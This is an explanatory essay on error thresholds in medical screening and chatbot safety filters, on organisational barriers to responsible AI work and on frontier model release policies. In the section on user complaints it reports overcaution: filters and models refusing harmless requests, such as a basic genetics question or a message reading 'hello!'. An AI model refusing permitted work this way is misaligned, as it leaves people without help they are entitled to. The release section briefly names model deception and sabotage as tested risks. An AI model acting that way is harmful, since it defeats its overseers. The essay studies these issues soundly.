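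Suppose a model estimates the probability p that a patient is ill, and a doctor can either order a scan or do nothing. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, such as the worry and expense of an unnecessary scan. Let M be the cost of a missed case, meaning how much worse off an ill patient is without the scan. The scan is unnecessary with probability 1 − p, so ordering it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. The scan is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

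p > F / (F + M)

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a probability of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so the team has to decide how many unnecessary scans would be as bad as one missed cancer, but it doesn't have to measure either harm on its own.

The formula also works in reverse, giving the ratio that any threshold implies, even if nobody chose that ratio. *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis* (2026) cites an earlier finding that half of primary care clinicians would treat a suspected infection at a probability of 42.3%. A clinician with that threshold implicitly considers a missed infection about 1.4 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

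### Screening 10,000 patients

Imagine a screening programme for 10,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill. The team can choose between two settings:

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients caught | 180 | 150 |
| Ill patients missed | 20 | 50 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 980 | 294 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 16% | 34% |

Setting A finds 30 more ill patients but raises 686 more false alarms, or about 23 for each extra ill patient found. A is therefore better only if a missed case is at least about 23 times as bad as a false alarm. The formula gives the same answer, because 30 of the 716 extra patients flagged under A are ill, or 4.2%, which is the threshold for a ratio of 23.

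If the team decides that a missed case is only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the errors under A are equivalent to 980 + 200 = 1,180 false alarms, those under B to 294 + 500 = 794, and those with no screening to 2,000. A team that compared A only with no screening would approve A and overlook the better option. Accuracy would be an even worse guide, since a model that flagged nobody would be right about 98% of these patients.

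### Rarer diseases and unreliable probabilities

If only 20 of the 10,000 patients were ill, and the test still caught the same share of ill patients and wrongly flagged the same share of healthy ones, A would find three more ill patients than B but raise about 699 more false alarms. A missed case would have to be about 233 times as bad as a false alarm to justify choosing A. The probability threshold would not change, but far fewer patients would have a high enough risk to reach it.

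All this assumes that the model's probabilities are right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 10 of every 100 patients it gives a 10% risk turn out to be ill. Suppose the team considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm and so sets the threshold at 10%, but the model's scores are double the real risk. Patients with a score of 10% then have a real risk of 5%, and the team is ordering scans as if a missed case were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Risk can be overestimated like this when developers train a model on patients in a specialist hospital and doctors then use it in general practice, where the disease is rarer.

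Such a model may still rank patients in the right order, so testing its ranking would not reveal the fault. The team can compare predictions with what happened to local patients and correct the scores. It can also count the errors at several settings, as in the table above, because this works even if the probabilities are wrong.

### How medical teams choose

Clinicians sometimes choose the alert threshold. In PREDICT, a programme described in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025), they see, for several thresholds, the number of alerts, the share of real cases caught and the share of alerts that are correct. They weigh these figures against how many alerts they can handle.

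Two of the selection rules in the roadmap would lead to opposite choices in the screening example. Youden's index is the share of ill patients caught minus the share of healthy patients flagged. It favours A, with 90 − 10 = 80 points against 75 − 3 = 72 for B. The other rule limits the number of alerts for each real case detected. A limit of three excludes A, which produces 6.4, and just allows B. Youden's index gives both percentages equal weight, but because there are 49 healthy patients for every ill one, this treats a missed case as 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

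Developers can also fix the share of cases the system must catch. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) summarises a study in which researchers set a threshold meant to catch 95% of melanomas. The system caught 96.8% of the 95 melanomas but cleared only 37.4% of the 508 other lesions, leaving about 318 false alarms. If every alarm led automatically to a biopsy, each false alarm would mean a needless procedure. If doctors treated the score as one piece of evidence, the number of needless biopsies would depend on how often they overruled it.

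The eye-screening software tested in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026) had a target of 99%, because missed cases are generally considered worse than false alarms in screening. This is a good reason for a high target, but it doesn't explain why it was 99% rather than 95%.

Some thresholds depend on assumptions about how well staff will perform. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) examines a system that would dismiss low-risk mammograms so radiologists could concentrate on the rest. If radiologists found 30% of the cancers they would otherwise have missed in those remaining scans, the system could dismiss about 36% of the caseload without increasing missed cancers overall. If they found 70%, it could dismiss about 53%. A hospital that set its threshold using the higher figure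 would miss more cancers than before if its radiologists fell short of it.

Hospitals can't always choose the threshold at which an AI tool flags a scan. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (2026) compared two chest X-ray tools at the manufacturers' default thresholds, partly because adjustable thresholds were not available for both. A hospital that uses a tool with a fixed threshold also adopts the manufacturer's view of how bad each kind of error is, probably without knowing what that view is.

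### What experts, developers and patients say

Arbelaez Ossa, Lorenzini and colleagues (2024) interviewed 41 experts on AI in healthcare, mostly in Europe, for *Integrating ethics in AI development*. Only nine had a technical background, while 13 had a medical one and 12 worked in ethics, so the study is better evidence of what people around developers think than of what developers think.

As in lending, a good average can hide unequal errors. One technical expert imagined a medical model that scores very well overall but makes all its errors on Black patients. The expert also asked whether a standard should slightly reduce errors for everyone or greatly benefit a small group, and "who loses out" in each case. A policy expert thought that the medical community should decide how to distribute risk, and that the decision "should not be left to the developers and the provider".

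Patients were more concerned about what would happen to them after an alarm. Benda, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *A Qualitative Interview Study Investigating Patient, Health Professional, and Developer Perspectives*, interviewed 18 patients, eight health professionals and a similar number of developers about a tool that predicts depression after childbirth. The tool recommended a mental health referral when the risk was above 30%. That threshold implies a missed case is about 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, which seems low for an illness that can endanger a mother and her baby. Patients had trouble understanding why the threshold was set there, and one asked, "what about those people in the middle?"

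Some patients feared that a high score could lead child protective services to take their child. A developer who thinks of a false alarm as an unnecessary appointment will underestimate the harm it does to these patients. If a missed case does 10 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, the threshold for flagging a patient is 9%. If fear raises the harm of a false alarm to 5, the threshold rises to 33%. Patients who are afraid may also hide their symptoms, which makes the model's data less accurate.

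The developers in this study, who had not worked on the tool, felt responsible for making predictions accurate and reducing bias. One said that patients' views were missing from their research but doubted that developers should be the ones to ask for them. Benda and colleagues conclude that there are no robust methods for setting thresholds for action. The formula covers the arithmetic, so the main thing missing is a good way to determine F and M.

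Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, compared the groups more directly. In 2023 they interviewed 20 developers, 20 clinicians, 20 adolescents and 20 caregivers about tools that infer a person's mental state from phones and wearable devices. They counted how many people in each group raised certain conditions for trusting a result:

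| Condition for trust | Developers | Clinicians | Adolescents | Caregivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the tool is accurate and well tested | 6 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Clear criteria for classifying people | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Agreement with one's own beliefs and experience | 3 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Agreement with other trusted sources | 1 | 8 | 5 | 8 |

Developers mentioned accuracy most often, adolescents mentioned their own experience, and caregivers mentioned other sources they trusted, such as a doctor. These are small numbers from open-ended interviews, and someone who didn't mention one of these may still care about it. Clinicians were the most interested in cutoffs. One asked, "Why is the cutoff 15 and not 20?"

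These habits affect what a threshold achieves. An adolescent who trusts only results that match their feelings will ignore many false alarms, but will also ignore a correct warning about something they haven't noticed. A developer who counts that warning as a caught case overstates the benefit.

### Filters on general-purpose models

The same reasoning applies to the safety filters on chatbots. A false alarm is a legitimate request that the filter blocks, and a missed case is a harmful request that the model answers. Harmful requests are probably much rarer than most diseases. Suppose 100 of 10 million biology requests are harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It stops 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 1,000 legitimate requests for each harmful one. Blocking that many legitimate requests is justified if the harm is a biological weapon,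 but not if it is a rude joke.

Anthropic made this kind of choice with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request, and when one raises an alarm, a less capable model usually answers instead. A false alarm therefore does less harm than it would if the request were refused outright. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are likely to be harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

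Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two reasons: misuse could be catastrophic, and waiting for a better filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August 2026 the company retrained the filter, and the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. That figure doesn't measure how many harmless requests the new filter still blocks. Anthropic checked that the filter still generally caught harmful requests, but the announcement gives no rate for missed cases.

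The company's best-known figure is also hard to interpret. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, this includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions wrongly interrupted. The average also covers all users, so those who ask only about harmless topics, such as recipes, lower it.

According to *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026), an article from The Register, the classifier diverted the first message in essentially every session for a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation. One of those messages contained only the word "hello!". For people who work on disease, the classifier can intervene far more often than the 5% average suggests.

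Moving a threshold trades one error for the other, but a better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company widened the safety margin on cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, yet the safeguards caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. It also reports that the model itself rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. That test used Mythos 5.1, the version with more permissive safeguards, so it is probably weak evidence about the classifiers that Fable users complain about. On its help page for the current version, Fable 5.2, Anthropic acknowledges that there are still too many false alarms.

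OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra also reports progress on both errors. It says the model handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones, but gives no rates. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. This fits the formula, because the same question is more likely to be harmful if it comes from someone with a suspicious record. But a person flagged by mistake will get many false alarms instead of one.

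### What users complain about

Some complaints are about a wide safety margin that the company chose, but others suggest that the filter is not very good. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), written by a biologist, reports that one Claude model refused to explain a basic term in genetics in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. No weighting of false alarms against missed cases would justify refusing the first and allowing the second. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects reports that Google's app blocked harmless fiction and a question about converting a document, while failing to block explicit images. The blog exists to document AI's faults and gives no error rates, so it cannot show how common this is.

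The biologist also tested several models on a colleague's question about removing human cells from patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while all the others answered. The colleague, a molecular biologist, gave the top grade, 85%, to the answers of two models whose weights anyone can download. One question proves little, but it points to a common mistake in estimating M, which should include only the harm that the answer adds. If a freely available model gives the same information, a refusal wastes the scientist's time and probably protects nobody. That argument is much weaker for a task that only the most capable models can do.

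A hidden safeguard creates a further problem, because users may get a worse answer without knowing why and so cannot object. After criticism of its limits on using Fable 5 to develop other AI models, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make those limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, warning that users might see more false alarms as the company refined the classifiers.

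### Who should set the costs

Showing clinicians the error counts, as PREDICT does, is better than leaving the choice to developers. But clinicians have their own interests, since they have to deal with the alerts. Someone also needs to ask patients what a false alarm would mean for them. That person should be trained to do so, given the doubts of the developer whom Benda and colleagues interviewed. A hospital could then publish the ratio it used so patients and doctors could challenge it.

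With chatbots, the company usually decides for itself how much weight to give false alarms and missed cases, and it gets more feedback about false alarms. Users notice when a filter blocks them and can complain or switch to a competitor, but a prevented attack produces no such response. The people at risk from a missed case may not be customers. For the most serious misuse, it would make sense for a public body to set a minimum catch rate and for companies to publish their rates of both errors, with false alarms broken down by profession.

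Companies can also avoid part of the trade-off by learning more about the user. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals more permissive safeguards for biology. A question that looks risky from an anonymous account is much less risky from a verified vaccine researcher, so the company can answer it without changing how it weighs false alarms against missed cases. Verification is less useful to students, amateurs and scientists at institutions the company doesn't recognise.

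### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. In the screening example, setting A misses 20 of the 200 ill patients. If 40 of the 200 belong to a minority and all 20 missed patients are among them, the programme catches every ill patient in the majority but only half of those in the minority. In the urinary infection study, researchers tried to prevent a similar disparity by lowering the threshold one percentage point at a time until the model would have missed no more diagnoses in any demographic group than physicians did. Such a rule protects the group that the model serves worst, but it can mean more unnecessary treatment for everyone else. The researchers presented it as an exercise and did not recommend it as policy.

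Irreversible harm is easy to undercount. A hospital can offer another screening next year, which helps a patient with a slow disease but not one with a fast-growing cancer, so the two cases need different values of M. The follow-up to an alarm matters just as much, because an unnecessary second scan is easier to put right than an unnecessary operation. Irreversibility can also justify starting with a strict filter, as it justified leaving photographs out of the anti-trafficking tool. But a strict filter can itself do permanent harm if it delays research that would have saved lives.

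The formula is least useful for very rare disasters. It works well for medical screening because errors average out over thousands of patients. But if a catastrophe is a billion times as bad as a blocked request, the threshold for blocking is a probability of about one in a billion, and nobody can check whether a classifier's estimates are right at that level. Testing doesn't help much either. The Hacker News reports that, on certain cyberattack tasks, an external partner found no harmful single-turn request that Fable 5 would carry out. That is reassuring, but even 300 tests without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of 1%.

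A small change in a guessed probability could justify blocking almost everything instead of almost nothing. It is more practical to start with a broad block and work out which requests are clearly harmless. Anthropic did roughly this when it rewrote its biology rules with detailed exceptions for benign uses.

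## Getting the time, money and authority to reduce a risk

Comparing a model's errors across groups takes staff time, and correcting them can delay a launch. The developer who notices a problem usually doesn't control the schedule or the budget, so someone more senior has to approve the work. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, and in more than 120 of them researchers reported that responsible AI work often had a lower priority than other AI development. Nearly all the studies mentioned a lack of organisational support.

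These figures are counts of papers, not companies, but the complaint appears in the earliest studies, from 2019, and still appears in those from 2025, so it probably isn't confined to a few badly run teams.

Much of the shortage is in staff. According to the review, responsible AI teams are severely understaffed and particularly lack designers, policy staff and people who work with users. Managers hire for products first and assign engineers to the main model. The remaining staff must fit their checks into the product team's existing schedule. Lancaster and colleagues in 2024 and Smith and colleagues in 2025 both found that time pressure was a main obstacle, often leaving time for only a superficial look at bias. A superficial check can itself do harm, because it lets the company say it has tested for bias.

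### Whose job it is

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, 21 of them in the United States. They included engineers, product managers, lawyers and policy staff, and all did responsible AI work that affected real products. The researchers found them through referrals and their own contacts.

Eleven of the 26 did this work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Some volunteers didn't know how to present it in their performance reviews, since companies mostly judged people on work that brought in revenue. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model it was preparing to release. The volunteers weren't paid for that first investigation and sometimes put their careers at risk by doing it.

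When one interviewee raised algorithmic fairness at work, colleagues asked, "Whose job is this?" A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had seen ethical problems but could not get the team to communicate well with the data scientist's own managers. More senior people made the decisions. Several others said colleagues listened to them because they were senior. Whether a concern was acted on could therefore depend on who noticed it.

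Deng and colleagues found that companies have since created more paid roles, so the share of volunteers may well be lower today. A paid role makes clear who is responsible for raising concerns, but that person may still have no power to act on them.

### Launches, targets and reorganisations

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning but did not specialise in responsible AI. The team contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements, so the most secretive companies are probably under-represented.

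Ali and colleagues call these employees "ethics entrepreneurs". They could not order a product team to change anything, so they had to find allies and persuade people one at a time. Most colleagues were friendly. One participant remembered no hostility, only teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

The product manager was usually the one who could make time for the work, and also controlled the money. Fixing a flaw in the original data meant paying for new data or new labels, and the ethics staff sometimes had to ask the product team to use its own budget. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training the model, when a major change meant missing the launch date. Participants had better experiences when they joined a project at the idea stage, because their suggestions could still influence the plan.

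Company targets made persuasion harder. One participant had been an intern at a large company that depended on keeping users engaged. The intern's job was to look for evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down. The evidence had to link the platform to real-world harm, although the company did not ask for similar proof before continuing as it was. The intern never saw any evidence that was strong enough.

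Some staff responded by trying to make fairness a target. One had heard early on that if the chief executive adopted a main company metric related to ethics, it "would have just changed everything". Metrics do get attention in a company that manages by them, but Widder (2024) warns in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* that relying on quantified practices can make people's own experience of harm seem less legitimate. A complaint that doesn't affect the metric may then be easier to dismiss.

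Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. The intern had three bosses in three months. Many other employees may not have known whom to approach with a concern. When Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six people are far too few to estimate how common this is.

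One director said he had never needed the fairness team and that small teams could not keep auditing every product. Academics had criticised his company several times for racial bias in its algorithms, so his confidence seems misplaced. But he was right about the workload, and a few specialists at a large company need some way to decide which products to examine.

More recent studies describe similar pressures. The nine practitioners in Malone-Gawu's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025) often had to justify fairness work in workplaces driven by deadlines, budgets and performance metrics. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a problem beyond resources. Its researchers spent part of 2023 inside one technology organisation, where they sat in on three governance meetings, eight project meetings and four working sessions. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates, checklists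 and audits, but concluded that the more pressing problem was that practitioners felt disconnected from these processes and resisted them. Extra time will achieve little if developers think the process has nothing to do with their model. The study covers a single organisation, but the researchers saw the resistance for themselves.

### What engineers can get changed

What a concern is about also affects how far it gets. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. They asked about software in general and let people define "ethical" for themselves. The most common worries were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). People chose to take part because they had a concern to report, so these numbers don't show how common each worry is among engineers.

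The researchers then sorted the concerns by how much of the organisation's business they called into question:

| Scope of the concern | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | Possible errors in safety simulations for construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data entry error |
| A feature | Making a product more inclusive, for instance for people with one hand | The company did not pursue it, because "nobody asked for it" |
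| A product | A model to find customers likely to take on unsustainable debt | No change to the model's design would have resolved the concern |
| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer thought there was no point in raising it |

The crane company wanted accurate simulations as much as the engineer did, especially after several well-publicised accidents, but the engineer at the payday lender would have been asking the founders to close their company. A firm can therefore respond well to reports of bugs and still ignore every objection to what it sells. In the earlier lending example, an analyst who finds that a coding error lowers women's scores will probably get it fixed, but will find it much harder to persuade the bank to accept lower profits for a fairer result.

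Widder and colleagues found that even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their ethical concerns. Some needed the income or had an insecure immigration status, and others faced an unhelpful workplace culture or incentives that discouraged them from acting. The researchers concluded that efforts to improve ethics should help engineers build power, including collective power, and not just spot problems.

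That conclusion is convincing for safety faults, where engineers often know more than their managers, but less so for disputes about a whole industry. Some engineers object to all military work while others consider it a duty, and the public deserves a say too. Giving engineers more power would also empower those with poor judgement.

### Fear of speaking up

A 2024 survey of 421 software developers suggests that few would refuse an order. Researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo found that 74% would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool for monitoring citizens, and that more than half regretted the social impact of a project at their current company (IT Brew, *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer*, 2026).

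The 74% were answering a hypothetical question, and some may have thought such a tool was justified. But fear is plausibly part of the explanation. Andrew Duca, who founded a tax software company, told IT Brew that developers worry about whether they could find another job. He also thought high salaries lead people to overlook a lot.

Rob Howard, who runs an AI education company, suggested talking to a manager privately and asking to move to another project. Moving may spare the developer the work, but someone less worried will probably take over. Duca suggested finding colleagues who share the concern, so that nobody looks like a lone complainer. That seems more likely to change the project, and it spreads the risk of speaking up across the group.

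People who are paid to raise concerns can be just as exposed. One participant interviewed by Ali and colleagues had started his company's AI ethics work. He left because he expected to discover a serious problem around launch and have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. Many participants mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who worked on AI ethics at Google and left in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. *An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022) describes her departure as a dismissal, while Google says she resigned. Other employees took her departure as a warning. Participants thought people from marginalised groups ran the greatest risk, although their experience of discrimination may help them recognise it in a product.

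After three workshops with 19 AI practitioners, Ryan and colleagues recommend ombudsmen, ethics review committees and trustworthy outside organisations that whistleblowers can turn to. According to a review by Deng and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2024) also want accessible external routes for cases where internal ones fail. Deng and colleagues add that nobody has settled how charities or journalists could support these external routes.

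Reporting a problem outside the company is most useful when the company knows about a harm and hides it. It is less suited to the everyday case where a team has two days for a test that needs two weeks, because there may be no proven harm to report and a journalist would have little to publish. An employee in that position needs someone inside the company who can postpone the deadline.

### Authority to delay a launch

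Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a machine learning conference and asked 13 groups of four to six people how an AI company could do better. Several groups wanted people at many levels to have a veto, from individual employees to oversight committees, investors and board members. They thought no other consideration should override a decision to stop a system. The participants were already interested in responsible AI, so their enthusiasm for a veto isn't surprising.

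If nobody can override an employee's veto, one mistaken employee could block a useful medical system indefinitely, and the people it would have helped would have no say. A right to pause would be safer. The employee could stop the launch until a named senior manager had examined the evidence and answered in writing. The manager could still go ahead, but the written answer would show that someone had raised the problem.

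A few participants in the study by Ali and colleagues worked at companies with a more formal system. Each project began with an impact assessment, and if this identified a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve the product. This system addresses the director's objection about workload, because the committee examines only some products. It also moves the discussion earlier, when changes are easy to make. Participants generally liked the system and compared it to the privacy and security checks companies already carry out.

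The initial assessment is the weak point, because a product team that wants to avoid the committee has a reason to describe its project as harmless. Somebody outside the team should check a sample of the answers. Committees also need real power. Deng and colleagues found that companies have been setting up more oversight boards, but review boards with outside members remain rare and often lack clear authority or resources.

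### Start-ups and large companies

Start-ups have more trouble finding resources for this work, according to the review. Crockett and colleagues (2021) found that people in small businesses understood why they should test for bias or explain their models, but the need to keep the business running limited how much of this they could do. A start-up with a few months of funding may run out of money during a long delay, whereas a large company can postpone one product and rely on income from its others.

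Small firms also tend to have fewer formal rules. One participant in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) worked in a small team that relied on a verbal agreement to keep devices with sensitive data in the office. Another said their small company didn't have a big budget for safety.

Start-ups do have one advantage, which is that a developer can often raise a concern directly with the founder. In a large company, the same concern may have to pass through a product manager, a director and a committee, any of which may change in the next reorganisation. But access to the founder helps little if the concern threatens the company's only product. The engineer at the payday lender imagined telling the founders to shut down or lose an employee, and expected them to reply, "Alright, leave, I guess."

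There is less evidence on start-ups than on large companies. Ali and colleagues studied firms with about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees, so their advice about committees may not work for a company of eight people. An investor or a major customer could instead require an outside test before paying, which would give the founders a financial reason to allow time for it.

### Four ways to win support

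Deng and colleagues identify four arguments that practitioners use, or think would work, to get support from their teams and managers.

**It will take less effort.** Developers are more willing to run a check that fits into the tools they already use and makes clear what to do with the result. Some of the staff Ali and colleagues interviewed focused on making automated ethics tools as easy to use as possible, so that more product teams would adopt them. This argument works well for routine tests, but it does little for problems that need a long conversation with the people affected, because no tool can shorten that conversation much.

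**It will pay off in the long run.** Fixing a problem before launch usually costs less than fixing it afterwards, and a scandal can drive customers away. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed raised questions in meetings like "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" (ProPublica is an American investigative news organisation). One participant in the study by Ali and colleagues rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams "make a better product".

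**Customers want it.** In studies by Schor and colleagues (2024) and by Gutierrez Lopez and Halford (2025), work on explaining models gained support once customers visibly asked for it. An immediate sale is more persuasive than a distant threat to the company's reputation. Funders can have the same effect. Ryan and colleagues cite an interviewee whose organisation focused on human rights because the Austrian government required it as a condition of funding. But the people at risk are often not the customers, as with applicants rejected by a bank's lending software or an employer's hiring software.

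**The law requires it.** A legal duty makes responsible AI work a condition of doing business rather than an optional extra. It is most effective in companies that already have a legal or compliance department, but even an expected law can lead companies to create policies and hire staff. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed agreed that regulation would make leaders take the work seriously, especially if it came with fines. Some feared poorly suited rules, such as a requirement that every platform collect demographic data. The EU's decision to postpone its rules for high-risk systems has probably weakened this argument for now, since a manager can reasonably say that the deadline is further away.

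### The trouble with arguing from profit

Critics say the profit argument produces only superficial compliance. Deng and colleagues cite research by Metcalf and colleagues (2019) and Mittal and colleagues (2024) on organisations that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, without addressing the underlying harm. Hadley and colleagues (2024) found companies that followed ethical practices only when these suited their business. Many practitioners shared this worry.

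Supporters of the argument reply that it gets work funded. Ryan and colleagues quote an interviewee from an earlier study who said that "those footing the bill" will resist ethics guidelines unless the guidelines are economically viable. A fairness test that a company pays for to protect its reputation can still find a real problem, and the applicants benefit whatever the company's motive.

The argument stops working when a check costs a company more than it can expect to save. Suppose that checking the bank's lending model costs $100,000, and the bank thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has a bias which will become public and cost the bank $1 million. Even if the check is certain to find the bias, it saves the bank only $50,000 on average. The people wrongly refused loans might lose far more than $1 million between them, but the bank's calculation doesn't include their losses.

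Suppose there is also a 20% chance that a regulator will find such a bias and fine the bank $1 million. The average saving rises from $50,000 to $250,000, which covers the cost of the check. The law has made the bank bear part of a cost that previously fell only on applicants.

It seems better for an employee who can't point to such a law to use the profit argument only where it is true, and to say openly when the reason for a test is the harm to other people. Exaggerating the chance of a scandal could work once, but if no scandal follows, managers will be harder to convince the next time. The company also should not let public relations decide what to test, because the worst harms may fall on people journalists rarely write about.

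### Building on someone else's model

Downstream developers build products on other organisations' models. Their managers can give them plenty of time and money, but can't give them access to another company's training data. Customers will still blame the product if its answers are biased or false.

How much these developers can change depends on how they get the model. If they can download its weights (the numbers set during training), they can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. If they use it through the maker's interface, they can usually write instructions, filter its inputs and outputs, or switch to a different model. Neither kind of access reveals all of the model's training data.

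The maker of the model may also not know how people use the finished product. Deng and colleagues describe a provider that wants to test its system for bias but needs sensitive data held by another company. The result is that responsibility is blurred and companies have a limited view of earlier decisions. Deng and colleagues call this the "accountability horizon", a term they take from Cobbe and colleagues (2023).

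Gao and colleagues studied downstream developers in three ways. They interviewed 18 people for about an hour each, 13 of whom they found by contacting 667 users of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They surveyed 86 others through Prolific. Finally, they sorted 874 incidents from a public database by the kind of failure involved, with some incidents counting under more than one heading:

| Concern | Importance to developers (out of 5) | Share of incidents |
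|---|---|---|
| Content of fine-tuning data | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Privacy leaks from the model | 4.55 | 2% |
| Content of the model's original training data | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Storage and handling of data | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Reliability | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful or biased output | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Careless or unintended use | 4.21 | 30.9% |

Developers gave the highest scores to problems that rarely appear in the database. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to misuse. That may be right, but all the scores are high and close together. In addition, the database records failures that the public can see, so if a chatbot insults someone, the incident looks like harmful output even if bad training data caused it. Developers may therefore be right to worry about data.

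The interviewees' methods are more concerning. Fourteen of the 18 described testing their models for safety, but only five mentioned looking into the model's background and only three mentioned looking into the content of the datasets. Eight trusted the companies they depended on, such as model makers, to follow good safety practice, often because of the company's reputation. One tested a language model by asking it some randomly chosen questions. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 100, a test with 20 random questions has about an 82% chance of missing the problem.

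User feedback could reveal some of what such tests miss, but collecting it was the least frequent of the safety measures the survey asked about. About 13% of respondents never collected it. Some interviewees used documentation to warn users about a model's limits. One mentioned disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility, much like the developers who left ethics to the users of their tools.

The survey respondents rated a lack of staff and poor documentation of models and datasets as the highest obstacles, both at 4.26 out of 5. Lack of time and money scored 4.00. Losing performance for the sake of safety scored lowest, at 3.72, although 64% still considered it a challenge. These developers seem to have more trouble finding people and information than deciding how much performance to give up.

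One interviewee, a developer at a large organisation, asked the legal or compliance team about sensitive customer data, and "if they say no, I just stop". Many people in the other studies had nobody who could give such an answer. But a compliance team can't supply missing facts about a model, so its approval may rest on the same incomplete documentation the developer has.

Gao and colleagues recommend that model makers publish and update details of training data, test results and intended uses. They also suggest a checklist for each stage of development and light, tiered safety certification. Better documentation would probably help small teams most. A model maker can run a general safety test once, while thousands of downstream developers would each have to pay to repeat it. Downstream developers would still need to test their own products, since only they know whether those products will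 answer questions about films or medicines.

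## Deciding whether to release a frontier model

Downstream developers can build only on models that other companies have decided to offer. A bad decision about releasing a frontier model can hurt people who have never used the model, because an ability that helps a programmer fix a security flaw can also help a criminal exploit one. The few companies that make these models mostly follow rules they wrote themselves.

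### From testing to release

Anthropic and OpenAI go through roughly the same steps:

1. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or exceeding its instructions.
2. They compare the results with limits the company has written down in advance.
3. If the model has reached a limit, they add safeguards such as filters, restricted access and monitoring.
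4. They judge how much risk remains.
5. The company withholds the model, releases it to selected users or releases it generally.

A team that finds the remaining risk too high can go back, add more safeguards or retrain the model, and test it again.

The written limits are usually capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a company has to strengthen its safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in the policies of nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

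Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second if it could help a well-funded team make new weapons of this kind by standing in for the rare experts the team would otherwise have to recruit. The third covers models with enough autonomy and access to sensitive systems that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself.

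Anthropic has tried to make the fourth threshold measurable. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by nine, doubling would fit two such years into one and multiply it by 81.

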